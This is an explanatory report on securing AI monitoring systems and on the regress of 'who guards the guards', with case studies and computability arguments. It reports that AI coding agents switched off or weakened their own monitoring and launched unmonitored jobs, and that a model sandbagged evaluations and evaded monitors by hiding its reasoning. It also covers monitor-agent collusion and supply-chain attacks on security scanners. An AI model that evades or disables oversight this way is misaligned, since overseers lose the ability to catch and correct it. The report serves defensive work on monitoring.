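# Who Guards the Monitor? Infinite Regress and Layered Defence in Securing AI Monitoring Systems

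## Why monitors need securing, and three ways a chain of guards can end

AI monitoring means watching an AI system while it works, usually with other software, so that someone can step in when the system does something harmful or unexpected. A monitor is any tool that watches an AI system or its surroundings and reports, blocks or raises an alarm. Some monitors filter a system's inputs or outputs, some record events, and some look for unusual activity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such methods as nearly universal in the most advanced AI systems. It adds that people often consider them an essential part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

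A monitor is itself a computer system, with code, settings and passwords. It can crash, and an attacker can take it over, so anyone who relies on it has a reason to protect it. The obvious protection is another tool, which has code, settings and passwords too. The regress is the chain in which a monitor needs a second monitor to secure it, the second needs a third, and so on.

### A coding agent and its monitor

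A company might run an AI coding agent, a language model that can edit files, run commands and launch other programs with little supervision. Software around the agent logs each command, its result and the agent's stated reasoning. Another language model, the monitor, reads the log and labels each stretch of work harmless or suspicious. A suspicious label alerts an engineer on duty, who can stop the agent. The monitor's code and credentials (the keys and passwords it uses to open the log and send alerts) are on the same company network where the agent works.

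Large developers use similar arrangements. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises a post of 29 October 2026 in which OpenAI described its own. Lightweight classifiers screen most activity, a reviewer model reads an agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent takes a closer look at whatever the reviewer flags. Traffic from the company's internal coding agents skips the classifiers and goes straight to the reviewer. The monitor's exposed position is also realistic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI disclosed two such cases that month.

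In the example, the company could secure the monitor with a permission rule that stops the agent's account from changing the monitor's code. But anyone with an administrator's password could rewrite that rule in the settings of the access-control server, so the company could add a scanner that raises an alarm whenever those settings change. If the scanner sends its alarms through the same messaging service that carries the monitor's alerts, a fault in that service would silence both. A watchdog program could test the service every minute. These three additions would leave the company better protected, but nothing would protect the watchdog.

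The Roman satirist Juvenal raised this worry when writing about husbands who put their wives under guard. He asked who will guard the guards themselves (*quis custodiet ipsos custodes*), and added that a clever wife begins with them. Some five centuries earlier, in Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the Nobel lecture by the economist Hurwicz (2007), starts from this contrast.

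### A correct monitor and an intact monitor

People who talk about trusting a monitor may mean that it judges correctly or that it is intact. It judges correctly if, given a true log, it flags the harmful work and nothing else. It is intact if it is switched on, runs the program the company installed, receives the real log, and sends alerts that reach a person.

Most published figures concern correctness. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) replayed recorded runs of AI agents on workplace tasks and had a language model judge what the agents did. The test set had 81 harmful runs and 68 safe ones. When the model examined every action, it caught 81.5% of the harmful runs, so its miss rate (the share of harmful cases a monitor lets through) was 18.5%. A cheaper version, in which simple rules chose the actions to examine, caught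 72.8%. Some of the extra misses occurred because the records identified browser clicks by element number and not by the text on the button, so the rules could not tell what the agent had clicked. Nobody had tampered with anything in these cases.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot delete, alter or forge the records. This is reasonable when studying one problem at a time, and their design supports it by letting agents add entries to a separate log store but not read or change existing ones. However, they measured the 81.5% score assuming the monitor's integrity, without testing it.

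For the company with the coding agent, the two properties multiply. If a disabled monitor catches nothing, then

chance of catching harm = chance that the monitor is intact when harm occurs × chance that an intact monitor flags it.

Suppose a monitor is as good as the one that examined every action. If it is intact on 90% of the occasions when the agent does something harmful, it catches about 73% of the harm. If it is intact on half of those occasions, it catches about 41%. Ordinary uptime is a poor estimate of how often the monitor is intact on those occasions. A monitor can run for 99.9% of the year and still be off during every harmful action if the agent turns it off first, which is the wife's tactic in the poem.

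Writers now apply Juvenal's line to both problems, which may be one reason people confuse them. Cerf uses it in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?*, a column only about correctness, where he asks how anyone can tell when a neural network has made a wrong decision and whether "watcher networks" might give warning. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies it to any arrangement in which one AI system oversees another, and covers both whether weaker supervisors can reliably oversee more capable models and the risk that the overseer and the overseen will collude.

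Collusion is hard to classify under this distinction. A monitor whose files nobody has touched might collude with the agent because both run on the same underlying model, or might be misled by reassuring text that the agent has planted in the log. These count as failures of correctness, since the installed program is running and its alerts get through, but measuring the miss rate on ordinary runs reveals little about them.

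The distinction matters because one chain of checking may be easier to build than the other. A checker has to understand the agent's code to check a verdict on it, but not to check that the monitor is running. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, makes this point about safety controls generally: a verifier can establish whether a process is still running, or whether an agent has crossed a boundary, without being able to do the agent's task. Lu cautions that this does not hold for every safety property. Where it does, the guards can become simpler further up the chain, which gives the company some hope of ending it.

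### What the company relies on

A fail-closed design stops the watched system when its monitor stops working. If the company's monitor crashes overnight, the coding agent halts until the monitor is back. A fail-open design lets the agent continue unwatched. Lu applies the fail-closed rule to tests of AI agents, where activity must stop once evaluators can no longer monitor it adequately. Zhang and colleagues faced a small version of the problem in their experiment. The safety guardrails on their auditing model sometimes refused to process a request, mostly when the run was malicious, and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection instead of letting the run pass.

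Fail-closed design, which halts the agent when the monitor stops, removes the easiest attack, crashing the monitor. The monitor still needs a guard, because some component has to detect that it has stopped, and because a monitor can be running and useless. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that in one of the cases at OpenAI, the monitor kept recording findings while no human received an alert. A fail-closed rule would not have halted the agent there, because the monitor was still running.

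The trusted core of a system is the set of parts whose failure alone would break its security. Security engineers call it the trusted computing base. "Trusted" here means that the system depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. In the example, the core extends beyond the monitor to the software that writes the log (a false log hides what happened from the monitor), the messaging service, and the administrator's account on the access-control server.

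A trust anchor is the component, person or institution that the rest of a system relies on and that nothing above it checks. The log-writing software is in the company's trusted core, but it is not a trust anchor if another program regularly compares the log with what the agent did. The administrator's account probably is one. Many organisations have trust anchors that nobody chose and that became anchors only because no one added a further check.

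### Agrippa's trilemma

Philosophers have long known a similar problem about how beliefs are justified. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, trace it to Agrippa, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the first century AD. If someone keeps asking for the reason behind a belief, then the reason behind that reason, the chain can go on for ever, return to an earlier claim, or stop at a claim with no reason behind it. The sceptics held that none of these justifies the belief. They argued that an endless chain has no point where the support begins, and that a circle relies on the claim in dispute. Stopping at any claim is arbitrary unless there is a reason to stop there, and that reason would extend the chain.

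Each option has defenders. Foundationalists, following Aristotle, accept starting points that need no further proof. Coherentists hold that beliefs support one another as a system. Infinitists accept the endless chain, a position that had almost no advocates until Peter Klein took it up around 2000. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* describes these as, respectively, finite chains that do not repeat, finite chains that do, and infinite chains that do not repeat. The same three structures describe what the company can do about its monitor, with "is secured by" in place of "is justified by".

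One option is to keep adding guards, but Hurwicz points out that an infinity of guardians is not usually available. Endless series are not a problem in themselves; the whole numbers, for example, go on forever. Atkinson and Peijnenburg cite the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's rule of thumb that a regress tends to be harmful when each step is a precondition of the one before it. A chain of guards seems to fit that description if the monitor is worthless until its guard is secure, but much less so if a mediocre guard already makes the monitor somewhat safer. Some people in AI safety favour lengthening the chain through nested oversight, in which a trusted weaker AI oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. In practice any such chain is finite, and its last member is a trust anchor.

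A chain of guards can end in a circle, with monitors checking one another. Hurwicz describes a ring of three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Hurwicz says the ring works if being watched makes a guard honest, but that is a big assumption. Critics of coherentism point out that a set of statements can all fit together and all be false. Similarly, three monitors controlled by one intruder can report that the others are healthy.

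A chain of guards can also stop at a trust anchor. The anchor could be a component small enough for people to verify completely, a piece of hardware, or people and their institutions. Hardware can supply attestation, a signed statement about which software a machine is running, so that the company need not rely on the monitor's own report. Hurwicz's lecture has rough counterparts from outside computing: parking-lot devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit, officials whose ethics rule out corruption, and voters who can remove officials from office. Voters are partly an anchor and partly a loop, because Hurwicz places them above the other guardians but notes that the lowest guardians also guard them. Real systems often combine the two.

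The sceptic's objection to stopping is somewhat weaker in security. Agrippa objected that the last claim has no support at all. Nothing checks a trust anchor while it runs, but the company may still have good grounds for relying on it, such as a mathematical proof, years of testing, or a design so simple that little can go wrong. Someone can question those grounds in turn, so the philosopher's regress continues, but the chain of running software that the company has to build and pay for ends at the trust anchor.

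### Layered defence and the likelihood of failure

Developers usually respond to unreliable safeguards by adding different ones. Layered defence, or defence in depth, combines several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The company might run its agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, and add a rule filter that blocks dangerous commands, while the monitor keeps reading the log. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes its layers as a way to "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favours layers over the search for one extremely dependable technique, because no known technique is dependable enough.

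These are claims about likelihood. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) presents layering as a way to reduce the chance of harm, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the claim behind it arithmetic, a matter of multiplying miss rates. The regress is instead about what stands at the top of the chain and why anyone should rely on it. The company could make harm much rarer with a sandbox and a filter and still not know what guards the last tool in the chain. It could also have a trust anchor that reliably keeps its monitor intact, even though the monitor misses half of what it should catch. If the company only wants a low enough chance of harm, it may not need to solve the regress.

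The company does need to know that the chance of every layer failing is low. Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives that chance only if their failures are independent, meaning that one layer's miss does not make another's more likely. On the company's network, a single administrator's password might control the sandbox, the filter and the monitor. Anyone who obtained it could switch off all three at once. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared weakness defeats several layers together. The three layers would then offer little more protection than the password does, and the company would be back to asking what guards the password.

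## How monitoring and security tools fail

A monitor can fail because someone takes it over, someone or something switches it off, it receives too little information, or it crashes. All four have happened since 2024 to widely used tools or at a leading AI developer, and only the takeover involved an outside attacker.

### A scanner taken over

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many companies run it automatically in their release pipelines, the scripts that test, package and publish new versions of their software. In March 2026, attackers turned it into a tool for stealing credentials.

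Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the start of the attack to late February. Attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and extracted a privileged access token, which works like a password for programs. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones kept working. According to the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), the team took a few days to replace the credentials and did not revoke them all at once, so an attacker who still held a valid token could have used it to copy the new ones. Microsoft (2026) also attributes what followed to access left over from the earlier incident.

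The attackers used that access on March 19, at about 17:43 UTC. Companies often set their pipelines to fetch a tool by its version tag, a label that points to one snapshot of the code. Anyone with enough control over the repository can move the label to a different snapshot. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on trivy-action, the package that runs Trivy inside GitHub pipelines, and all seven tags on a companion package. They also published a malicious version of Trivy itself. A company could therefore run the attackers' code on its next scan without having changed its settings. The Trivy team contained the attack about three hours later, but Aqua Security treats any pipeline that fetched trivy-action by its tag up to 05:40 UTC the next morning as potentially compromised.

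The one tag that survived was protected by GitHub's "immutable releases" setting. According to GCVE, the team had enabled the setting on March 4 and had published only that version since. However, GitHub's "Immutable" badge doesn't prove that a tag is safe. Aqua Security found it beside the poisoned tags too, possibly because the attackers moved the tags first and locked them afterwards.

The hijacked scans still gave correct results. Roughly the first half of the attackers' 204-line script stole credentials, and the rest was the original scanning code, so each scan ended with the usual report. In the terms used earlier, Trivy was still correct but no longer intact. A company that tested its scanner by planting a known vulnerability would have found nothing wrong.

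Aqua Security had not yet closed every way in. On March 22 the attackers returned, published two more malicious versions and made some of the company's internal code public.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

*When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon* (Hartman and Johnson, 2026) traces how the attackers used the credentials from each break-in to carry out the next. By March 20 they had infected more than 66 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. On March 23 they hijacked tools from another security company, Checkmarx, and on March 24 they reached LiteLLM.

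LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from a company's programs to any of more than 100 AI model providers, so a typical installation stores a key for every provider the company uses. Hartman and Johnson cite a finding by the security firm Wiz that LiteLLM is present in 36% of the cloud environments Wiz monitors. The company in the running example could easily send requests from both its coding agent and its monitor through one such gateway.

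LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, in their release pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give three reasons in *Security Townhall Updates* why a bad scanner could do so much damage there. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, the credentials for publishing LiteLLM were stored in that environment as permanent secrets, and the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version. The scanner needed to read code, but it also had access to publishing credentials it had no use for.

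Accounts differ on how long the two malicious LiteLLM versions were available on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. Dholakia and Jaff put it at about 40 minutes, as does the maintainers' notice, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Hartman and Johnson say about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and that figure is the most reliable, since PyPI ran the registry and imposed the quarantine. It also fits the download count better. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but at LiteLLM's usual rate of roughly 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would account for only about 68,000, even if every install had fetched a malicious version. Despite its 40-minute estimate, the maintainers' notice warns everyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day.

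Nobody reported a problem until more than half of those two and a half hours had passed. The harm lasted much longer. In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive of data from the theft to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

### Why attackers choose scanners

Kiran Raj, a researcher at Endor Labs, says in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* that the attackers chose their targets because security tools tend to run where the valuable credentials are. According to the US government's entry in the vulnerability record, an attacker inside Trivy could reach everything in the pipeline's environment, including cloud credentials and database passwords.

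Scanners also get little scrutiny, and pipelines often run nothing to check them. Opening many files and then contacting an outside server would look suspicious in most programs, but a scanner normally does both. It opens files to read the software and contacts a server to download new lists of vulnerabilities.

Hartman and Johnson point out that the most diligent organisations, those scanning every build, had the greatest exposure. This matters for the regress because an extra guard can make a system less secure by giving attackers a way in, as happened with LiteLLM.

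After the March incident, LiteLLM's developers split their pipeline into isolated environments and began signing their container images (ready-to-run copies of the software) so that users could verify where they came from. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that on October 21, 2026, its own pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. A signature shows only which pipeline produced a release, so it could not reveal that an attacker had used the pipeline to publish malicious code.

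The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the developers' analysis of the cause. In May someone put a file containing the master key to an internal platform in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. In October an attacker used it to get a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, and from there the tokens of two engineers. Until that week, releases had needed approval from an account locked to a particular device. The team had relaxed the rule so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it, and the attacker used one stolen token for each step. A two-person rule protects against one careless or dishonest engineer, but does very little against an intruder who holds two engineers' tokens.

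At Aqua Security in March and at LiteLLM in October, attackers got in with credentials that each team already had reason to replace, so neither team would have learned anything new from another scanner reporting the exposure.

### A monitor switched off

According to The Straits Times, OpenAI disclosed on October 20, 2026, that two of its AI agents had weakened its internal monitoring during routine coding work after taking ordinary instructions as permission.

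Similar behaviour occurs outside OpenAI. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 transcripts of real coding-agent work and finds severe "monitor evasion" in 1.9% of the sessions that came from a public dataset. The category covers any weakening of monitoring or review without the user's permission, so 1.9% probably overestimates how often agents switch off a safety monitor. But coding agents run so many sessions that even a much lower rate would produce cases regularly.

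OpenAI made one change in response and was planning two more. The completed change was to Auto-Review, an automated reviewer that OpenAI requires for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Help Net Security reports that Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures. It now has specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring, which looks for agents acting against their developers' intentions.

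Auto-Review guards the monitor, but OpenAI then has to protect Auto-Review's own settings too. Auto-Review also has to work out from context whether a proposed change would weaken monitoring. The agents had just got this wrong while following ordinary instructions, and a reviewer reading the same instructions might make the same mistake.

OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case, an accepted argument that monitoring is adequate, for every category of job that runs on its computers. It would automatically terminate any job that falls short, including, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, jobs with no safety case at all. This would replace a default under which jobs could run unless something stopped them.

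The default matters because agents start other jobs. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI had seen several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. OpenAI was still monitoring the agent, but not what it had launched. If agents launch 1,000 jobs in a week and ten lack monitoring, through error or otherwise, the old default lets those ten run unwatched until someone notices. The new default stops them without anyone having to work out why monitoring was missing, though this inconveniences some engineers.

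Changing the default still leaves a need for guards. Some program has to match each running job to its safety case and stop the ones that fail, and someone has to decide which safety cases are good enough. The program's task is at least easier than Auto-Review's, since it could check for a valid approval and a live monitor without judging an agent's intentions. It has to check both, because an agent could remove the monitor from a job halfway through while the job's category still had an approved safety case.

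OpenAI does not yet know why the agents acted as they did. It is testing whether they failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. If they misunderstood, clearer instructions may solve much of the problem. But agents that tend to evade monitoring would still look for whatever a better-briefed reviewer misses. The new default is the stronger remedy because it would help in either case, but it was only a plan when OpenAI announced it.

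Keeping the monitor on is worth this trouble. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

### A monitor that sees less

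Many AI monitors rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. A monitor that reads this text may find a harmful plan before the model carries it out. The method works only as long as models write such plans down.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, writes down less of its reasoning than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. According to the system card, the technical document published with the model, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*,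 Astra often produces shorter reasoning and more often leaves it empty or nearly empty.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reached similar conclusions. Transformer reports that the institute found Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, without writing any reasoning. That is roughly ten times better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The result undermines an assumption behind this kind of monitoring, that a model has to think in writing to do anything difficult. The institute's testers also had less to read than they expected, because up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that users normally receive were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

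In these cases, the monitor was intact but less likely to flag the harm. If thinner reasoning lowered that chance from 80% to 60%, a perfectly protected monitor would still miss 40% of harmful actions. Guarding the monitor would not help, and neither would adding a second monitor that reads the same text, at least where the evidence is absent.

OpenAI's view of the risk is more mixed. Its evidence comes largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

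The flag count is hard to interpret because a model would receive fewer flags if it behaved better, but also if it behaved just as badly and revealed less to the monitor. OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, such as tests of whether the model stays within its authorised scope, so the better behaviour may well be real. But as models reveal less, it becomes harder to use the monitor's own figures as evidence that monitoring works. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a limitation of its alignment results.

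The remedy is to give monitors other evidence, such as the agent's commands and their results, which the agent cannot leave out if separate software records them. Business Today reports that OpenAI also uses activation probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity instead of its text. These sources cannot yet fully replace chain-of-thought monitoring, which Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote "has no good substitute now". The company says it will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

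### A security tool that crashed

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can monitor almost everything the computer does, and malicious programs have trouble removing it, but a serious error in the kernel crashes the whole machine.

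The update was a small file of detection settings. It called for 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again when they restarted and loaded Falcon, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures.

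CrowdStrike used a separate program to check each settings file before release, and it passed this one. The company later found that the file and the checking program were both built on the mistaken assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, so the check could not expose the error. CrowdStrike had also sent the file to customers everywhere at once. It has since released such files in stages, so that a bad one should crash a small number of machines first.

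A fail-closed rule, which halts a system when its monitor fails, is usually tolerable for a coding agent, but halting a hospital's computers can do more harm than running them for an hour without the monitor.

### Where a guard is needed

The malicious versions of Trivy and LiteLLM and the faulty CrowdStrike file all reached users through official update channels. The update channel is therefore one of the first places to guard, and much of the protection there requires no additional monitor. A company can specify the version it wants by a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, which nobody can redirect the way the attackers redirected Trivy's tags. It can also use a "cooldown", as PyPI recommends, to skip any package released less than, say, three days ago. Every malicious LiteLLM release in March and October was gone within about three hours, so that rule would have avoided all of them.

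Delaying updates is especially risky for security tools. A monitor that receives new detection rules three days late cannot recognise the newest attacks in the meantime, and PyPI itself warns that some security fixes should not wait. Cooldowns also depend on somebody finding the problem during the delay. In March, PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users. Releasing updates in stages is a reasonable compromise for a monitor, although some machines must still receive each update first.

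The next step is to limit the monitor's own access. LiteLLM's scanner could reach publishing keys it did not need, and removing that access would have reduced the damage even if nobody had detected the attack. CrowdStrike's case is harder because Falcon depends on deep access to be effective. A sensible rule for the company with the coding agent is to let the monitor read the log and send alerts, and to give it no credentials for anything else.

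A part of the system that the agent cannot change should control whether the agent and the jobs it launches are monitored, and a job without monitoring should not start. The monitor's inputs also need protection, so software outside the agent's control should record its actions, and the monitor should not rely on the agent's written reasoning alone.

Each of these measures gives someone new authority to choose the approved version, issue the credentials or accept the safety case. In October, stolen tokens were enough for the attacker at LiteLLM to approve the release without having to defeat the release process. A company that guards its monitor in all these places still has to decide who holds the equivalent authority and how it would find out if someone else took it.

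## The argument that checking the checker never ends

So far this report has treated the regress as a practical problem, because every extra guard costs money and gives someone new authority that an attacker could steal. Some writers go further and claim that no chain of checkers can end in a certificate, however much a company spends. They argue from computability theory, the branch of mathematics about what programs can and cannot work out, or from a model of what a judge can perceive.

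### Yampolskiy's informal version

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) begins with mathematical proofs. A proof is only as trustworthy as the person or program that checked it, which leads to the same regress. The last checker is typically a single human, whose mind nobody can inspect. Letting a checker verify itself does not help, because a faulty checker could wrongly report that it works. Yampolskiy extends the argument to software in general and then to AI.

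This argument is hard to dispute, but it rules out only complete certainty. It also applies to a bridge engineer's arithmetic, which people rely on every day. Yampolskiy concedes that further checking makes an undetected error less likely, and that probabilistic checking should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". A company that wants a reliable monitor but does not demand certainty could accept all of this without changing its plans.

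*On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) adds a dilemma about the choice of monitor. An AI built for one narrow task may lack the breadth to judge a general one. A monitor more intelligent than the system it watches would be hard for people to understand or control, so it would become a new source of risk. Yampolskiy also quotes Turchin's proposal for something in between, a gatekeeper whose reasoning is so simple that nobody would need to secure it. The main point in dispute is whether that middle ground exists, and the informal argument does not settle it.

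### Rice's theorem

The formal versions rest on Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. "Behaviour" here means the output a program gives for each input, regardless of how the code is written. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. To decide means to always stop and give the right answer. Questions about the code itself, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, remain easy.

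The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a company had a perfect safety checker, it could do exactly that. For any program M, the company could write a new program that runs M silently and deletes the customer database if M ever stops. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops, so checking its safety would determine whether M stops. Therefore, no perfect safety checker can exist.

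Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem covers only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, and deleting a database happens during a run. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) therefore argues directly from the halting problem, as above, and reaches the same conclusion for safety.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that watching a program will eventually expose any forbidden action it takes, but that no method can confirm safety for every safe program. One example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This short, readable program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test a company could realistically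 run.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state a program can reach. In practice this rarely helps, because a program with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right must use roughly as much memory as the programs it judges. If it used much less, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. This result is probably the best support for the idea that only a powerful monitor can oversee a powerful AI, though it applies only to checkers that are never wrong about any program.

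### The supervisory tower

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, turns the regress into a theorem about a tower of AI systems. A general AI is at the bottom, a second AI has to certify that the first is safe, a third has to certify the second, and so on. The argument has four steps.

1. An adequate supervisor must itself be a general AI. A weaker supervisor looks at a limited part of the behaviour below it, and someone could design a system that behaves well there and badly everywhere else. To avoid this blind spot, the supervisor must be able to represent anything the supervised system might do. It must therefore be Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program given enough time and memory.
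2. Supervisors rewrite themselves. A fixed rule takes the current version of a supervisor and produces the next one, and this rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
3. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next version will keep the safety status of the current one. This follows from Rice's theorem, because "stays safe after a rewrite" is itself a non-trivial property of behaviour. (The step needs some technical conditions, mainly that programs with the same behaviour get rewritten into programs with the same behaviour.)
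4. Every supervisor therefore has the same problem as the system it supervises. A further supervisor could be added to vouch for the top one, but it would also be a general AI that rewrites itself. Any finite tower has a top that nobody has certified, and every certificate lower down depends on that top. In an infinite tower, the problem is present at every level.

The theorem improves on the informal regress argument by showing why adding levels would not help. Each new supervisor reintroduces the same difficulty, so there is no reason to expect it to shrink at higher levels.

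Gumbau Mezquita argues that this creates a dilemma for using AI to oversee AI. An overseer weaker than the system it oversees will miss some violations, and one strong enough to detect them is too strong for anyone to certify. The paper applies this to several well-known proposals, including debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. It concludes that each proposal places its overseer somewhere between weak and strong, and that no point in that range is safe.

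### A proof about one program

Undecidability is a fact about infinite collections of questions. No algorithm can correctly decide whether every program is safe, but this does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Kang and Kim make this point and explain how a finite proof can cover infinitely many runs. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, survives every step, and rules out a violation.

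For example, a small program might pass an agent's commands to a server only while a flag called "monitored" is on. To prove that no command ever gets through unmonitored, an engineer could use the invariant that the flag is on only while the monitor is connected. The engineer checks that the flag is off at the start, that every instruction that turns it on first confirms the connection, and that losing the connection turns it off before anything else can happen. These checks cover every sequence of commands, of any length, without running any of them.

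The tower theorem does not account for this. Its proof starts from the fact that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program, and concludes that no algorithm can certify that a particular supervisor will stay correct. Only the first claim follows from Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts elsewhere in the paper that an exhaustive search can settle whether a single fixed, finite system is safe, although the search may take impossibly long.

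*Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) rejects this reply, arguing that Rice's theorem applies even to a single program because a safety certificate must still cover all of that program's inputs. But the proof of Rice's theorem needs infinitely many programs, one for each halting question, so it does not apply to a single program. The paper is right that a finite set of tests cannot establish a claim about all inputs, but invariants can. Engineers have proved such claims about real software, including a compiler and the core of an operating system.

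Even a checker that never errs will fail to approve some safe programs. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) constructs one that runs the checker on its own code and misbehaves only if the checker approves it. The checker cannot approve this program without erring, so the program never misbehaves. Anyone who trusts the checker can work out that the program is safe, although the checker can never confirm it. This is mildly encouraging for chains of checkers, because a second checker with a different design could approve this program, although there would be another safe program that the second could not approve.

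Proof is much more useful for showing that a monitor is intact than for showing that it judges correctly. An engineer can state precisely what it means for alerts to reach a person, or for the agent to halt when the monitor disconnects. Nobody has an equally precise definition of "harmful work" in a coding agent's log, so there is nothing exact to prove about a language model that looks for it. Kang and Kim point out that even a sound proof depends on things people still have to trust, including the program that checked it and the match between the proved model and the system the company runs.

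### A monitor that does not rewrite itself

The tower theorem assumes that supervisors keep modifying themselves, but the monitor in the running example does not modify itself. Its code, instructions and model weights (the numbers set during training) change only when an engineer replaces them, so the question of whether it will remain correct after rewriting itself does not arise.

Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem does not apply to systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, but classes them as "narrow" rather than general. That label can mislead, because a frozen language model can still read code in dozens of languages and judge situations it has never met. It is narrow only because the paper's definition of a general AI includes open-ended self-modification. A monitor could therefore be frozen and still capable enough to notice most violations, which would place it between the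 two sides of the dilemma. The company would still have to test how well the monitor judges, but the monitor's behaviour would not change during the tests.

A monitor with frozen weights may still behave differently next month if it keeps notes between sessions or looks up documents that the agent can edit, so the company would have to freeze or protect those inputs too. The company also has to replace the monitor from time to time, because agents and attacks change. If a new version starts work before anyone has finished checking it, this creates what Gumbau Mezquita calls an uncertified window. The company can avoid the window by leaving the old monitor running until the new one has passed its tests, whereas an AI that rewrites itself can avoid it only by halting.

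A supervisor can even keep changing if it can change only in harmless ways, because the theorem applies only if some rewrite turns a safe program into an unsafe one. For example, a monitor that can add entries to its list of suspicious commands, but cannot change the code that sends alerts, will keep sending alerts whatever it adds.

### Checking actions as they happen

Certifying an agent means predicting everything it might ever do. Monitoring is easier because the company's monitor only has to check what the agent is doing now. It is usually quick to check whether a command will overwrite a particular file, and the system can block the command even if no one knows whether the agent is safe in general.

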